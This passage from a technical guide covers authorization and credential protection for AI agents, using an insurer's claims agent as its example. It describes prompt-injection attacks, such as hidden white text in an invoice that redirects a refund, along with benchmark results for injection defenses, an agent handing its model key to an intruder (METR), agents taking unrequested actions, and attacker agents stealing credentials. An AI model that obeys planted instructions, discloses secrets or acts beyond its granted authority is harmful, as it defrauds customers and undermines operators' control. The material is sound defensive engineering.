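| Records tool | Open the claimant's file | Refuse, because the audience is wrong |
| Documents tool | Open the repair invoice | Refuse, because the audience is wrong |
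| Refund tool | Pay £40 | Refuse, because the audience is wrong, even though handler 217 may issue refunds |
| Authorization server | Exchange it for one that allows changes | Refuse, because the reviewing agent would gain authority |

The last refusal happens only if the insurer's administrator has added a rule for it, because token exchange doesn't require the new access token to be narrower than the old one. The standard also treats nested agents as information only, so the letters tool should base its decision on the handler and the reviewing agent, and use the claims agent's name only for the log.

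The actor field has no settled rules for use between organisations. Parecki and colleagues let a client submit evidence of which agent is acting, but leave the way an identity provider should check that evidence to later extensions. They warn that without that check, a client might combine a genuine user's credential with an unrelated agent's and overstate what that agent may do. They also say that the client's identity can't be used as the agent's, since one client program may run several agents. So the insurer can use the table above among its own services today, but shouldn't assume that an outside supplier will read `act` or interpret it the same way.

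### Credentials that can only shrink

Token exchange needs the authorization server at every handover, which makes that server a bottleneck and a target for anyone who wants to stop the whole chain. Macaroons, an older kind of credential that researchers led by a team at Google described in 2014, remove this dependence because any holder can restrict them further without asking anyone.

A macaroon relies on HMAC, a keyed hash that nobody can compute without the key or reverse to find the key. The letters tool keeps a secret key *k* and gives the claims agent an identifier with a signature, *s*₀ = HMAC(*k*, identifier). To restrict the macaroon, the claims agent writes a condition such as "letter L-8841 only" and computes *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, condition). It can add "read only" in the same way, using *s*₁ as the key to get *s*₂. It then sends the reviewing agent the identifier, both conditions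 and *s*₂, but keeps *s*₀ and *s*₁ to itself.

The letters tool has *k*, so it can recompute the whole series and compare the result with *s*₂. It then checks that the request meets every condition. If the reviewing agent deletes "read only", it has to supply *s*₁, which it never had and can't derive from *s*₂. The agent can still add its own condition before passing the macaroon to a third agent.

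Macaroons provide less accountability. Their conditions limit what a holder may do, but don't identify the holder unless someone adds a condition that names it and the tool checks that name. The tool that verifies a macaroon also needs the secret key, which it could use to create new ones. This is harmless when the letters tool checks its own macaroons, but dangerous when several companies share a key. Biscuit, a later format, uses public-key signatures, so a service can check a credential without being able to create one.

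Shrinking credentials don't protect against an initial grant that was too broad, or against agents that combine their authority. For example, one agent might hold a credential for reading bank details and another a credential for sending letters. Neither credential has grown, but together the agents can send a customer's bank details to a stranger.

### Whether OAuth is enough

Engineers disagree about whether agents need new delegation protocols or only more careful use of OAuth. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, argues for OAuth. He points out that MCP's July revision introduced no fundamentally new concepts, and that companies have long dealt with programs that keep working after the user has left. An insurer that already runs an identity provider can extend it to agents and rely on staff who know how it fails. The article appeared on the website of the Agentic AI Foundation,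 which oversees MCP, so it comes from the side that has already chosen OAuth, though this does not weaken the point about existing staff and systems.

One argument for new protocols is that OAuth asks the handler for consent at the start, when neither she nor the agent knows what the agent will later decide to do. SlashID's *Breaking MCP at the Identity Layer* claims that four gaps remain even after enterprise-managed authorization, in which every access token is valid and nothing in OAuth raises an alarm. SlashID sells identity security and so benefits from such gaps, but the white-text invoice is an attack of this kind. Supporters of new protocols can also point to the unfinished rules for the actor field and to NIST's admission that current standards don't fully meet its tenets for agent identity.

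These complaints call for different remedies. The actor field needs agreed rules, which the working group that maintains OAuth can write without starting over. Shrinking credentials would be a useful addition for long chains of agents, especially where the authorization server is slow or unreachable. No delegation protocol would stop the white-text invoice, because that requires checks on individual actions. The insurer has little reason to wait for a new protocol before it gives up shared passwords and API keys, because OAuth already distinguishes the handler from the agent within the insurer's own systems.

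### Testing an access token at the wrong tool

Many of these protections depend on each tool checking the audience field. A tool that skips this check works normally until someone attacks it, but the insurer can test directly for the missing check.

The tester has the authorization server issue an access token with the refund scope but the letters tool's audience. She sends it to a test copy of the refund tool with a request to pay £1 on a dummy claim. The refund tool should answer with HTTP status 401, which the specification prescribes for an invalid access token, and the payment system's log should show no attempt to pay. The access token must be valid except for its audience, because the refund tool may reject a token that has expired or lacks the refund scope without ever checking the audience. The tester also repeats the request with a correct access token, which should succeed. If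 that fails too, the refund tool may be down.

If four tools each have their own access token, there are twelve ways to pair a token with the wrong tool, few enough for a script to try after every update. The script should call each tool directly as well as through the gateway, because the gateway could reject a token that the tool itself would have accepted, and the test would miss the flaw.

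## Deciding what each agent may do

An access token with the right audience and the refund scope lets the claims agent call the refund tool. It usually doesn't specify which claim the agent may pay, the amount, or the receiving account. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that a scope can allow a program to make transfers but can't limit it to transferring $100 to Bob. An extension to OAuth lets a scope include such details, but then each payment needs its own scope, and someone has to approve every step. The insurer therefore needs rules at the refund tool.

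### Roles, attributes and capabilities

A role is a named set of permissions that an administrator assigns to principals. The insurer could create a role called "refund issuer", which permits calls to the refund tool, and assign it to the claims agent. A reviewer can easily see who has the role, but the role applies equally to every refund.

An attribute rule allows or refuses a request based on facts about the requester, the resource and the circumstances. The refund tool could allow a payment if the amount is at most £500, the claim is open and assigned to the handler named in the access token, and the receiving account matches the one in the customer's policy record. One rule covers every claim, but it depends on accurate records. If nobody closes a claim after settling it, the agent can pay it twice.

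A capability permits its holder to take a particular action on a particular object. For claim C-3307, the insurer could issue a capability to make one payment of up to £450 into the account in the policy record before 10:05. The permission closely matches the task, but a person or program has to create a new capability for every task.

| Request to the refund tool | Role | Attribute rule | Capability |
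|---|---|---|---|
| Pay £450 on C-3307 into the account on record | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Pay £450 on C-3307 into an account from an invoice | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |
| Pay £5,000 on C-3307 | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |
| Pay £450 on the handler's next open claim | Allow | Allow | Refuse |
| Repeat the first payment | Allow | Allow until someone closes the claim | Refuse |

The insurer can combine all three. The role determines whether the agent can reach the refund tool, the attribute rule sets limits that always apply, and the capability narrows those limits to one claim.

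The rules should list what the agent may do and block everything else. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers, including one that tested the opposite approach by having a language model look for ways around 1,709 published lists of forbidden commands. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists proved fragile, depending on the kind of bypass.

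Permissions also have to cover more than which tool an agent uses. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five levels of permission. For the claims agent, these are the tools it can see, whether the current step needs the tool it has chosen, the amount and account it enters, how much of a customer's file the records tool returns, and how much authority it passes to the reviewing agent. Developers can easily overlook what a tool returns. An agent that drafts a letter needs the claimant's address but not her bank details, so the records tool should leave them out.

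### Permissions for a plan that doesn't exist yet

Least privilege means granting only the authority a task needs, and only while the task needs it. This is hard for the claims agent because it plans its work after the insurer has granted its authority, and different plans need different permissions.

Suppose the agent has to check whether a repair price is reasonable. It could compare the invoice with the insurer's own price table, or it could send the invoice to an outside valuation service, which would then also receive the claimant's name and address. Zhou and Zhang (2026), discussing a similar choice in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that an intrusive plan may need every permission requested for it, even though the agent could do the task without them. They write *G* for the authority already granted and *A*(*π*) for the authority that plan *π* requires. The agent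 should look for a plan that would do the job well enough and for which *A*(*π*) ⊆ *G*, meaning that the grant covers everything the plan requires. It should request more authority only if it finds none.

MiniScope chooses an agent's permissions by solving an integer program to find a minimal set of OAuth scopes that covers a proposed plan. It accounts for scopes that contain others. For example, a scope for editing claims may include reading them. Because MiniScope starts from a single plan, it can't correct an intrusive one.

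*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope's designers don't discuss whether there is only one lowest-weight set of scopes, and there may be several. To find a claimant's address, the agent could use a scope for the complete files of motor customers or one for the addresses of all customers. Neither scope contains the other, so the result depends on the weight someone assigned to each. The insurer should have the owner of the customer records approve those weights, since they determine whose data the agent sees.

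The agent often can't choose a plan until it has looked at the claim. Zhou and Zhang suggest granting authority in stages, beginning with limited permission to explore. But by the time the claims agent requests permission to pay, it may have read an invoice with a hidden instruction. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) addresses this problem for coding agents by fixing a ceiling on authority for the whole task before the agent reads any untrusted text. Any agent it calls on for help can receive only authority within that ceiling. The insurer could derive a ceiling from the handler's request to settle claim C-3307, such as one refund of up to £500 to the account on record, and nothing in the invoice could then raise that ceiling.

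Agents also exceed their task when no attacker is involved. Rashidi cites a measurement in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1%, and finds no access-control paper in the review that deals with this. A task ceiling would stop some of these actions, but not those that use permissions the task needs.

### The confused deputy

An agent can become a confused deputy, just as a tool can. The claims agent becomes one when it follows the white-text instructions in a repair invoice and uses its own authority to pay a fraudster.

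Authentication can't prevent this, because the request does come from the claims agent. The fault is that an invoice determined the account, and the insurer never authorized the use of invoices for that purpose.

Zhou and Zhang distinguish evidence from authority. A document may supply facts for a decision without giving the agent permission to do more. In the insurer's case, the agent can use the invoice as evidence of the repair price, but the account must come from the policy record or from a handler who has checked with the customer. The insurer should list the permitted sources for every sensitive value, including the amount, the account and the recipient of a letter.

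It then needs to enforce these rules outside the model. Muruaga (2026) argues in *Bounded Agents* that an instruction in the agent's prompt can't replace this enforcement, because the model may ignore the instruction or an attacker's text may override it. The paper cites a competition in which attacks succeeded against all 13 leading models tested, at rates between 0.5% and 8.5%. The refund tool can instead compare the requested account with the policy record, and the wording of the white text doesn't affect that comparison.

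*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited frameworks for building agents and found that they control which tools an agent has but don't check by default whether each call is authorised, so developers have to add that check themselves.

Such a check stops someone from diverting a payment but does not stop every fraud. If a claimant invents a repair and asks for payment into her own account, the account matches and the refund goes through.

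### Checking calls and arguments

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) is a program that sits between an agent and its tools and checks each call against a list of rules. A rule might allow a refund only for claim C-3307 and only up to £500. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Ordinary logic software then determines whether each change would widen what the agent may do. Progent applies a narrower rule immediately, but a wider one needs approval, so an attacker can't widen the agent's authority just by fooling the model that writes the rules.

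*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) also checks where a value came from. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to pay the recipient named in a particular bill. ToolFence accepts the account number from that bill and rejects a different number from another message, even if the tool and amount are the same. It tracks the stage of the task and the number of uses, so the agent can't repeat the payment. If the agent needs a permission that the original plan left out, a separate model reviews the request.

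This wouldn't automatically stop the white-text fraud. If the handler tells the agent to pay the account in the invoice, the fraudster's account number comes from the approved source. The insurer has to designate the policy record as the approved source instead.

Both groups tested their systems on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads. They also used Agent Security Bench (ASB), which covers ten other scenarios. Li and colleagues added AgentLAB, where the attacker spreads the instructions over several records the agent encounters during a long task. Shi and colleagues automatically approved every request for wider rules, to imitate a careless user.

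| System, test and model | Attack success without → with the system | Success on ordinary tasks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | Little change | 6% of rule updates would need approval |
| Progent, ASB, GPT-4o | 70.3% → 3.9% | Little change | No figure |
| ToolFence, AgentDojo, Qwen3-max | 21.2% → 0% | 66.3% → 64.3% | 6.3 → 10.3 seconds per task |
| ToolFence, ASB, Qwen3-max | 40.2% → 4.2% | 71.5% → 67.2% | No figure |
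| ToolFence, AgentLAB, Qwen3-max | 76.3% → 29.4% | 62.4% → 61.1% | No figure |

Both systems stopped most of the simpler attacks with little loss of useful work, but the table can't show which is better because the models and attacks differed. The AgentLAB result is more relevant to an agent that reads many documents per claim. Li and colleagues explain that instructions spread over several records can make a harmful step look like a necessary part of the work, so the reviewing model approves it.

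They also tested ToolFence with individual parts removed, using ASB and another model, Llama 3.3. Without the checks on arguments, attack success rose from 5.1% to 24.0%. Without the review of missing permissions, the agent completed 35.8% of tasks under attack, down from 44.3% and lower than with no defence. A fixed list of permissions can therefore be secure and still make an agent much less useful.

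In a separate test, five of 285 unauthorised requests got past ToolFence. All five came from the same task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as a new landlord's. The insurer would face the same problem if a fraudster phoned a handler and persuaded them to enter a new account number.

A correct rule can also lose its restrictions before it reaches the tool. Zhou and Zhang describe a policy that allows one summary to go to one recipient, and a system that turns this policy into a credential for sending any mail. The mail service checks the credential correctly but still allows mail that the policy doesn't. The insurer can avoid this by having the refund tool itself check the account, or by having the gateway check it, as long as every request to the refund tool must go through the gateway.

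### Limits over a whole session

Role and attribute checks usually evaluate each request separately, so they can miss harmful combinations, such as reading a customer's bank details and then sending a letter to a stranger.

Muruaga's system keeps a history of the session outside the model and compares each new action with a list of forbidden combinations. For example, once the agent has read confidential data, the system can block it from sending anything outside the company. The list can also include longer sequences, to catch an agent that copies the data into a new document before sending it.

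When an agent delegates work, the system itself computes the new agent's authority. It keeps only the resources, actions and classes of data that both the delegating agent's authority and the new agent's role allow, and it merges their lists of forbidden combinations. If *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the permitted actions and *X*₁ and *X*₂ the forbidden combinations, the new agent gets *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂ and *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂. The new agent therefore never has more permissions or fewer restrictions than the agent that delegated to it.

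Muruaga tested this on AgentDojo by inserting the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate call, so the result didn't depend on whether the model fell for the attack. The system stopped every attempt to send data or money to an attacker. Without it, 75% to 100% of these attempts had succeeded, depending on the type of task. The system also reduced the success rate of destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0%, and of attacks that changed records or bookings from 90.5% to 12.1%.

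The checks took at most 0.24 milliseconds in 99% of cases, excluding network delays and the model's running time. They reduced the share of tasks completed more than ToolFence did. The share fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve risky actions, and by 13.9 points when nobody could.

The protection also depends on a complete list of forbidden pairs. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, removing a single pair raised successful data theft from 0% to 39.9%. Even with the complete list, 60.4% of the attacks that needed only one harmful action succeeded. The white-text refund is one of these single-action attacks, so the insurer needs argument checks as well as session limits. An attacker can also split the steps between two sessions, because the history resets with each one.

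Several agents can exceed a limit together even if each stays within it. If two copies of the claims agent work on the same claim and each may refund £500, they can refund £1,000 in total. Zhou and Zhang recommend a shared record in which an agent reserves part of the limit before it acts. The record must check and reserve the amount in one indivisible step, or both agents may reserve the same £500.

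A timeout causes a similar problem, because the first payment may have gone through without a reply and the agent may try again. An identifier for each payment lets the payment system recognise an exact repeat, but the agent may instead split the sum or use a different tool. The insurer should hold the reservation until the payment system confirms what happened.

### Confining the tool

Checks on tool calls can't detect what a tool does after it accepts the call. A document tool might open the requested invoice and also upload it to a stranger's server. *AgentBound* (2025) restricts the program that provides the tool, called an MCP server. The developer lists the kinds of access the server needs, such as reading files or using the network, and a user approves specific folders and web addresses. The server then runs in a container, an isolated environment that blocks all other access.

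The insurer could run its document tool with read-only access to the claims folder and a network connection only to the document store. A hidden instruction could still make the agent request the wrong invoice, but the tool couldn't delete the invoice or upload it elsewhere. Confinement protects the refund tool much less, because that tool needs its connection to the payment system and could use it to pay the wrong account. The insurer also can't put a container around a tool that runs on a supplier's machines.

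### Asking a person

A person can notice things that no rule covers. When people reviewed the initial rules and every request to widen them, attack success against Progent fell to 0% on AgentDojo. But frequent prompts lead to approval fatigue, and Li and colleagues note that users accept the vast majority of prompts.

An insurer can reduce careless approvals by asking handlers to review only unusual requests. Suppose an AI agent proposes 400 refunds a day, and 385 of them go to the account on record and meet every other rule. Handlers who spent 20 seconds on each of the 400 would need more than two hours and would be more likely to click without reading. If they reviewed only the other 15, they could spend two minutes on each, finish in half an hour, and have time to phone the customer.

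Muruaga's system scores each request by adding weighted values for how irreversible the action is, how much damage it could do and how sensitive the data are. An action that scores above a set threshold needs an approval that works once and only for the exact details shown. For a refund, the approver should see the proposed account, the account on record and the source of the new account number. To test whether handlers are paying attention, the insurer can occasionally insert a false request and count how many of them approve it.

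Approval helps only if the system holds the action until someone decides. In the Storm-3168 intrusion into Microsoft's Azure cloud in September 2026, the attacker used two compromised service principals, which are Azure's identities for programs. Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* reports that the attacker used one to explore the victim's systems for about 15.5 hours and the other to make more than 100 attempts to delete storage accounts in about seven minutes, or roughly one every four seconds. These identities didn't belong to AI agents, but an agent with similar permissions could do the same damage.

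The attacker deleted most of the targeted storage accounts. The requests looked authorised because the identity behind them had broad roles, including Contributor and Storage Account Contributor. Resource locks, which block deletion until someone removes them, and the storage service's own deletion protection stopped some attempts. The insurer should put such locks on its claim documents and backups, and make sure no agent can remove the locks.

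A 1Password survey of 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms, conducted in May and June 2026, suggests that excess access is common. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* reports that agents at about four in ten organisations reached data they were not approved to access. Among developers, 40% gave agents access that continued after the task, and 47% had seen an agent take an unintended action after following instructions buried in something it read. These figures are better evidence that the problem is widespread than of its exact size, because they rely on what staff noticed and remembered, and because 1Password is building a product to manage agents' credentials and so benefits from alarming results.

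### Testing what the agent could still have done

An agent can pass every test without a violation and still have far too much authority, because a normal run may never use the excess. Zhou and Zhang therefore argue that testers should check both what the agent did and what unauthorised actions it could have taken. *CreepScope* (2026) makes a related distinction between authorising each call and maintaining least privilege throughout a task.

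The insurer can turn this into a test with dummy claims and test copies of its tools:

1. Someone who didn't build the agent writes down which actions each claim permits, without prescribing a plan.
2. The agent works through 40 claims. Some contain hidden instructions, some involve a timeout during payment, and some have two copies of the agent working at once. The tester counts the forbidden actions that succeeded, the forbidden attempts that the controls blocked, and the permitted actions that they wrongly refused.
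3. Before the agent reads the documents, after it pays and after it finishes, a script uses the agent's current credentials to try 12 forbidden actions. These include paying another account, paying twice, opening another customer's file and deleting an invoice. The script works on a separate copy of the test data, so it doesn't disturb the agent's run.

Suppose the agent commits no violations on the 40 claims, but all 40 attempts to make a second refund succeed after it finishes. Anyone who took control of the agent at that point could have paid every claim twice. The insurer should fix this before deploying the agent, for instance by making each refund capability valid for only one payment.

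For payments and deletions, the insurer should accept no forbidden action that succeeds, whether the agent or the script attempts it. It should also set a maximum for wrongly refused actions, because a refund tool that refuses everything would otherwise pass. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring such refusals along with delays and the burden on users. The script can detect excess authority only for the actions on its list, so the insurer should add new forbidden actions whenever it connects a tool or changes a role.

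## Protecting credentials and limiting the damage when one is stolen

A thief who copies the claims agent's access token for the refund tool can do only what the tool's rules allow the agent to do. The insurer's API key for the model service usually has far fewer restrictions. Anyone who holds it can run the provider's models for any purpose, and the provider bills the insurer.

### Why thieves want model keys

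A thief can use a stolen model key within seconds or sell access to it, whereas he would have to find a buyer for a stolen customer list before earning anything from it. The key's owner pays for the thief's usage and also gets the blame, because the provider's records show every request coming from the owner's account. If a thief used the insurer's key to write scam emails, the provider might suspend the account, and the claims agent would stop working.

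According to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*, Google's threat researchers saw more buyers looking for AI accounts and more sellers advertising them during 2026, and the average advertised price per account more than doubled. Advertised prices don't show how many accounts changed hands. In *Inside the underground market for AI access*, Okta, which sells sign-in software, found sellers offering access at up to 90% off normal subscription prices. They got it by hijacking accounts or signing up under false identities.

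The Google researchers also found an exposed server where an attacker organised and checked stolen secrets in real time. It held more than 23,800 of them, including API keys for cloud platforms and AI services. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that another attacker used an AI coding chatbot and a group of agents to steal thousands of credentials in under six hours. That attacker worked from inside a victim's cloud account, so the requests came from legitimate addresses. The insurer therefore can't rely on blocking suspicious addresses.

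Attackers can also use stolen model keys to fund more theft. Moses reports on the AWS security blog that Amazon ran decoy model services from 3 October to 5 November, and that attackers' agents sent them requests containing the agents' own working memory. Black Engineer's *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks*, which relays AWS's findings, reports that stolen keys funded the search for more credentials in the most significant campaign. Attackers who don't pay for their models can afford to keep searching even when most searches fail.

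### How METR lost a key for three weeks

METR (2026), a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, described one such theft in detail. In March 2026, a METR researcher was running agents on a personal cloud machine and had deliberately put the agents' control page on the internet, behind a Google sign-in. An AI model had written the code for the page, and the sign-in check had a fault that made it fail open, so it silently stopped checking anyone. The page stayed open to the public for several days.

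METR suspects that the attacker found the page by searching public records of new websites for names that suggested AI agents. The attacker asked one of the agents for its model key, and the agent disclosed it. He also gave himself lasting access to the machine.

He used the key for three weeks on publicly available models. The usage would have cost about $600,000, but the model's developer had given METR free credits.

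METR gives three reasons why nobody noticed. Its staff often run very large evaluations and were used to seeing odd errors about rate limits, many of them spurious. Not every user could see on its usage dashboard which requests had hit those limits. And METR wasn't paying, so no budget ran out, and it couldn't set a spending limit on that kind of key.

METR's practice of keeping keys for public models separate from keys for unreleased models limited the damage, because this researcher had only keys for public models. After the theft, METR revoked the researcher's access, replaced every credential on the machine and tightened its rules about putting METR credentials on personal equipment. It also set up a security review for researchers who want to put an application on the internet, and added spending alerts to its keys where it could.

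### What a stolen key costs

The cost of a stolen model key depends on how fast the thief spends, how long he can continue, and whether a limit stops him first:

loss = min(*r* × *t*, *C*)

Here *r* is the thief's rate of spending, *t* is the time from the thief's first use of the key until it stops working, and *C* is the amount left under the spending limit, if there is one. Without a limit, the loss is *r* × *t*.

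In February 2026, someone used a Google Cloud key belonging to three developers in Mexico, who had no effective limit on charges. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* reports that they normally spent about $180 a month on AI services but were billed $82,314.44 for about 48 hours. The figures come from one developer's Reddit post, and how the key leaked is still in dispute. Google replied that customers are responsible for securing their own credentials. It had not reduced the bill when Tech Newsday published *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* on 5 March 2026.

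| | METR | Developers in Mexico |
|---|---|---|
| Length of misuse (*t*) | About 21 days | About 48 hours |
| Value of usage | About $600,000 | $82,314 |
| Average rate (*r*) | $1,190 an hour | $1,715 an hour |
| Loss if someone had revoked the key after four hours | $4,760 | $6,860 |
| Time to reach a $1,000 limit | 50 minutes | 35 minutes |

The thief in the Gemini case spent faster, but METR lost about seven times as much because the misuse lasted ten times as long. A $1,000 spending limit would have suited the developers, since it was over five times their normal monthly bill and would have saved them more than $81,000. METR would have needed a far higher limit to run its evaluations, so it depended more on noticing the theft quickly.

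The formula holds only if the provider enforces the limit immediately. If the provider updates its spending totals only every four hours, a thief spending at the Gemini rate could exceed the limit by almost $6,900. The formula also leaves out losses from stolen data, which can far exceed the cost of the computation.

### Minutes instead of days

Attackers who use agents leave defenders much less time to respond. In a case Microsoft disclosed in November 2026, an attacker's agent found an application's secret on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Five minutes after starting its search, the agent was copying data from Azure Key Vault, where Microsoft's cloud customers keep their secrets. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* adds that when some of the agent's requests failed for a technical reason, it corrected them and succeeded about 28 seconds later.

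Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) notes that the five-minute figure comes from one observed case and is not an average. Accounts differ on which software was used. Help Net Security connects the case to ARTEX, an open-source security-testing program whose agents plan and carry out attacks once given a goal. According to Cybersecurity360's *Artex*, Microsoft attributed the case only to agentic software in general.

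Strong password security does little to stop an attacker who holds an application's credentials, as the October 2026 compromise of ConnectWise showed. ConnectWise sells software to companies that manage other firms' computers. A group aligned with the Chinese state, known to Microsoft as Storm-0940, used ARTEX in the attack. The Tom's Hardware article *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports that the group's AI agents tried to guess passwords for 327 accounts at eight organisations. They made more than 151,000 attempts, all of which failed, and account lockouts stopped almost 98% of them.

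The group also held stolen credentials for several ConnectWise applications. An application signs in without a person, so the attackers needed neither a password nor anyone's approval. They tried the credentials on more than 2,250 customers' Microsoft 365 environments, and at one point made over 200 sign-ins in under four minutes with four credentials. The security firm Huntress counted successful sign-ins in more than 300 environments. A successful sign-in doesn't prove that the attackers took data, and nobody has established how they got the credentials.

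In some environments, the attackers added new secrets that would not expire until 2028, so a customer who replaced only the stolen credential would have left the attackers with access.

Speed makes these attacks easier to spot. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that ARTEX does not hide its bursts of requests and rapid retries by default. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that later tools may be less conspicuous. A defender who watches only for failed sign-ins would miss the use of stolen application credentials, because those sign-ins succeed. A more useful warning sign is one source signing in as several applications within a few minutes.

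The measures below are in order of value rather than ease, starting with those that leave a thief least to steal. A small firm that already uses an API key should begin with a spending cap, if its provider offers one, because setting one takes minutes.

### Replacing keys that never expire

Workload identity, which SPIFFE provides, replaces a stored key with short-lived credentials. Infobae reports that Microsoft recommends its own version, managed identities, wherever a service supports them. Several large cloud platforms also let programs call hosted models using workload identity.

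A stolen credential that expires after an hour stops working even if its owner never revokes it. Many owners never revoke the credentials they leak. GitGuardian, a company that sells software for finding leaked secrets, counted 28.65 million new ones in public code on GitHub during 2025. When it retested secrets that had been valid in 2022, more than 64% still worked in January 2026, according to Help Net Security. GitGuardian profits from concern about leaks, but the retest directly measured whether the secrets still worked.

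Workload identity doesn't help if an attacker controls the running program, because the platform will keep issuing new credentials to it. METR's attacker had lasting access to the machine and might have obtained credentials that way. Also, some model providers accept only API keys, so the insurer still has to store at least one key.

### Keeping the key where the model can't read it

METR's agent could disclose its key because the agent was able to read it. Telling the agent never to reveal the key would have been weak protection, and blocking access to secrets one tool at a time is also unreliable. Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world* describes a coding agent whose developers had hidden secrets from one of its tools, but another tool could still read the agent's own model key. An outsider could have exploited this by putting text where the agent would read it.

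Zhou and Zhang call it credential separation when an intermediary holds the credential and the agent never receives it. The insurer's gateway can be the intermediary once it recognises each agent by its own identity. It checks that the agent may use the requested model and has budget left, then adds the provider's API key and forwards the request. Before returning the answer, it removes any error message that might contain the key.

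The same arrangement works for tools whose software requires a key. zabuqasem's *AWS Security Digest #260* describes a design that gives an agent fake AWS keys. An intermediary checks each request and signs it again with the real keys.

If METR had used a gateway like this, the attacker could still have spent METR's credits by giving its agents work. But he could not have taken the provider's key, and METR could have ended the theft by cutting off one machine. SUDP, a stricter system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, also limits what a hijacked agent can request. The user approves a description of one operation, and a custodian that holds the credential carries out only an operation that matches that description.

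The intermediary holds everyone's keys, so attackers have good reason to target it. Operators use LiteLLM as a model gateway, and Microsoft has analysed a tampered release of it that stole credentials. The insurer should run the gateway on its own machine, approve each update before installing it, and let very few people sign in to it.

### Binding a credential to its holder

Anyone who has a copy of an API key or an ordinary access token can use it. OAuth has two ways to make a stolen access token useless by itself, and both tie the token to a private key that never leaves its rightful holder.

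One method uses mutual TLS. The authorization server writes a hash of the claims agent's certificate into the access token it issues to the agent. The refund tool compares that hash with the certificate on the current connection and refuses the request if they differ. This method is simple where the insurer already issues certificates to its programs. It is harder to use when an intermediary ends the encrypted connection and opens a new one, because the tool then receives the intermediary's certificate instead of the agent's.

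The other, Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), puts the proof in the request itself:

1. The agent creates a private key and a matching public key. The authorization server writes a hash of the public key into the access token.
2. For every request, the agent signs a short statement with its private key. The statement contains the type of request, the tool's address, the time, a number it uses only once, and a hash of the access token.
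3. The tool checks the signature and confirms that the public key matches the hash in the access token. It rejects old statements and should also reject repeated numbers.

A thief who finds the access token in a log can't sign a new statement. If he also copies a recent statement, he can use it only for a short time, and only for the same type of request to the same address. DPoP doesn't cover the contents of a request, so a compromised intermediary could change a refund from £40 to £400 and pass it on with the agent's valid statement.

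Neither method stops an attacker who controls the agent's machine, because they can make the agent's software sign for them. Storing the private key in a security chip prevents the attacker from copying it, but not from using it while they control the machine. Both methods also work only if the service that receives the credential supports them. A model provider that accepts plain API keys will accept a stolen one, so holder-bound credentials would have helped neither METR nor the developers in Mexico.

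### One key for each application, and a cap on each

Where API keys remain, the insurer should give each of its seven programs a separate one so that a theft stands out sooner. Suppose the claims agent normally spends £40 a day and the other six programs together spend £4,000. If a thief adds £300 a day, spending on a shared key rises by about 7%, which could be an ordinary busy day. On the claims agent's own key, spending rises to more than eight times the usual amount.

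Suppliers need to divide their credentials further. In the ConnectWise case, the attackers could use one application's credential at many customers. If each customer had required a different credential, each stolen credential would have opened only one customer's environment. But someone who broke into the supplier's central credential store would still have had them all.

Each key needs a spending cap, because separate keys alone don't prevent theft or limit spending. The insurer should base each cap on the program's busiest legitimate day and check whether the provider applies it to the key or to the whole account. If it applies to the account, a thief with one key can use up the allowance for all seven programs.

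The insurer needs a spending cap as well as an alert, because a thief can keep spending until somebody reads the alert. But once the thief reaches the cap, it also stops the claims agent, so the alert should trigger well below the cap, perhaps at half. The credential used to spend the money should not also allow anyone to raise the cap.

A spending cap doesn't protect data. The agent in Microsoft's five-minute case could have taken all the data it targeted without reaching one.

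### Scanning for leaks

Scanners look for text that resembles a credential. Infobae reports that GitHub's scanner is free for public projects and covers a project's full history, all its branches, comments and discussions. GitHub can also block a credential before it enters the project, which is better than finding it afterwards.

Deleting a leaked key from the current version of a file doesn't make the key safe, because the version history still contains it. GitGuardian tested this by running an ARTEX agent on a simulated project containing nine planted credentials. The agent found eight in every run in which it investigated, including one that the project's history showed as deleted in the change after it was added. Some of the prompts didn't mention credentials.

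The Storm-3168 attack on an Azure customer may have begun with a leak of this kind. According to Clubic's *Cette attaque pilotée par IA a ravagé un environnement Azure*, an employee had posted the credentials of one of the two compromised identities in a public GitHub discussion. Someone later edited the post, but the credentials remained in its edit history. Microsoft doesn't know whether the attackers used them.

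The insurer should therefore revoke any leaked key without waiting for evidence of misuse. It should then look for new secrets, accounts and permissions that someone may have created with it, like those the ConnectWise attackers planted. It also has to find the source of the leak. AWS quotes a customer who replaced a leaked key and soon received a second alarm because the application was leaking the new one too.

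Scanning comes last because it finds only secrets that have already leaked, and it misses some of those. Chen (2026), in *Introducing Agentic Secret Finder*, notes that pattern-matching tools work poorly on emails, chat logs and screenshots. Chen was announcing a Microsoft product that searches such places, but the limitation is real because a password in a chat message has no fixed format. A scan of METR's code also would not have revealed that an agent was giving its key to a stranger.

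### Timing the response to a decoy key

A decoy key looks like a real credential but grants no access, and it raises an alarm when anyone tries it. No legitimate program uses it, so false alarms should be rare. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* cites Microsoft as saying that decoys reduced the attack traffic reaching real systems.

The insurer can use one to measure *t*, the time in the loss formula:

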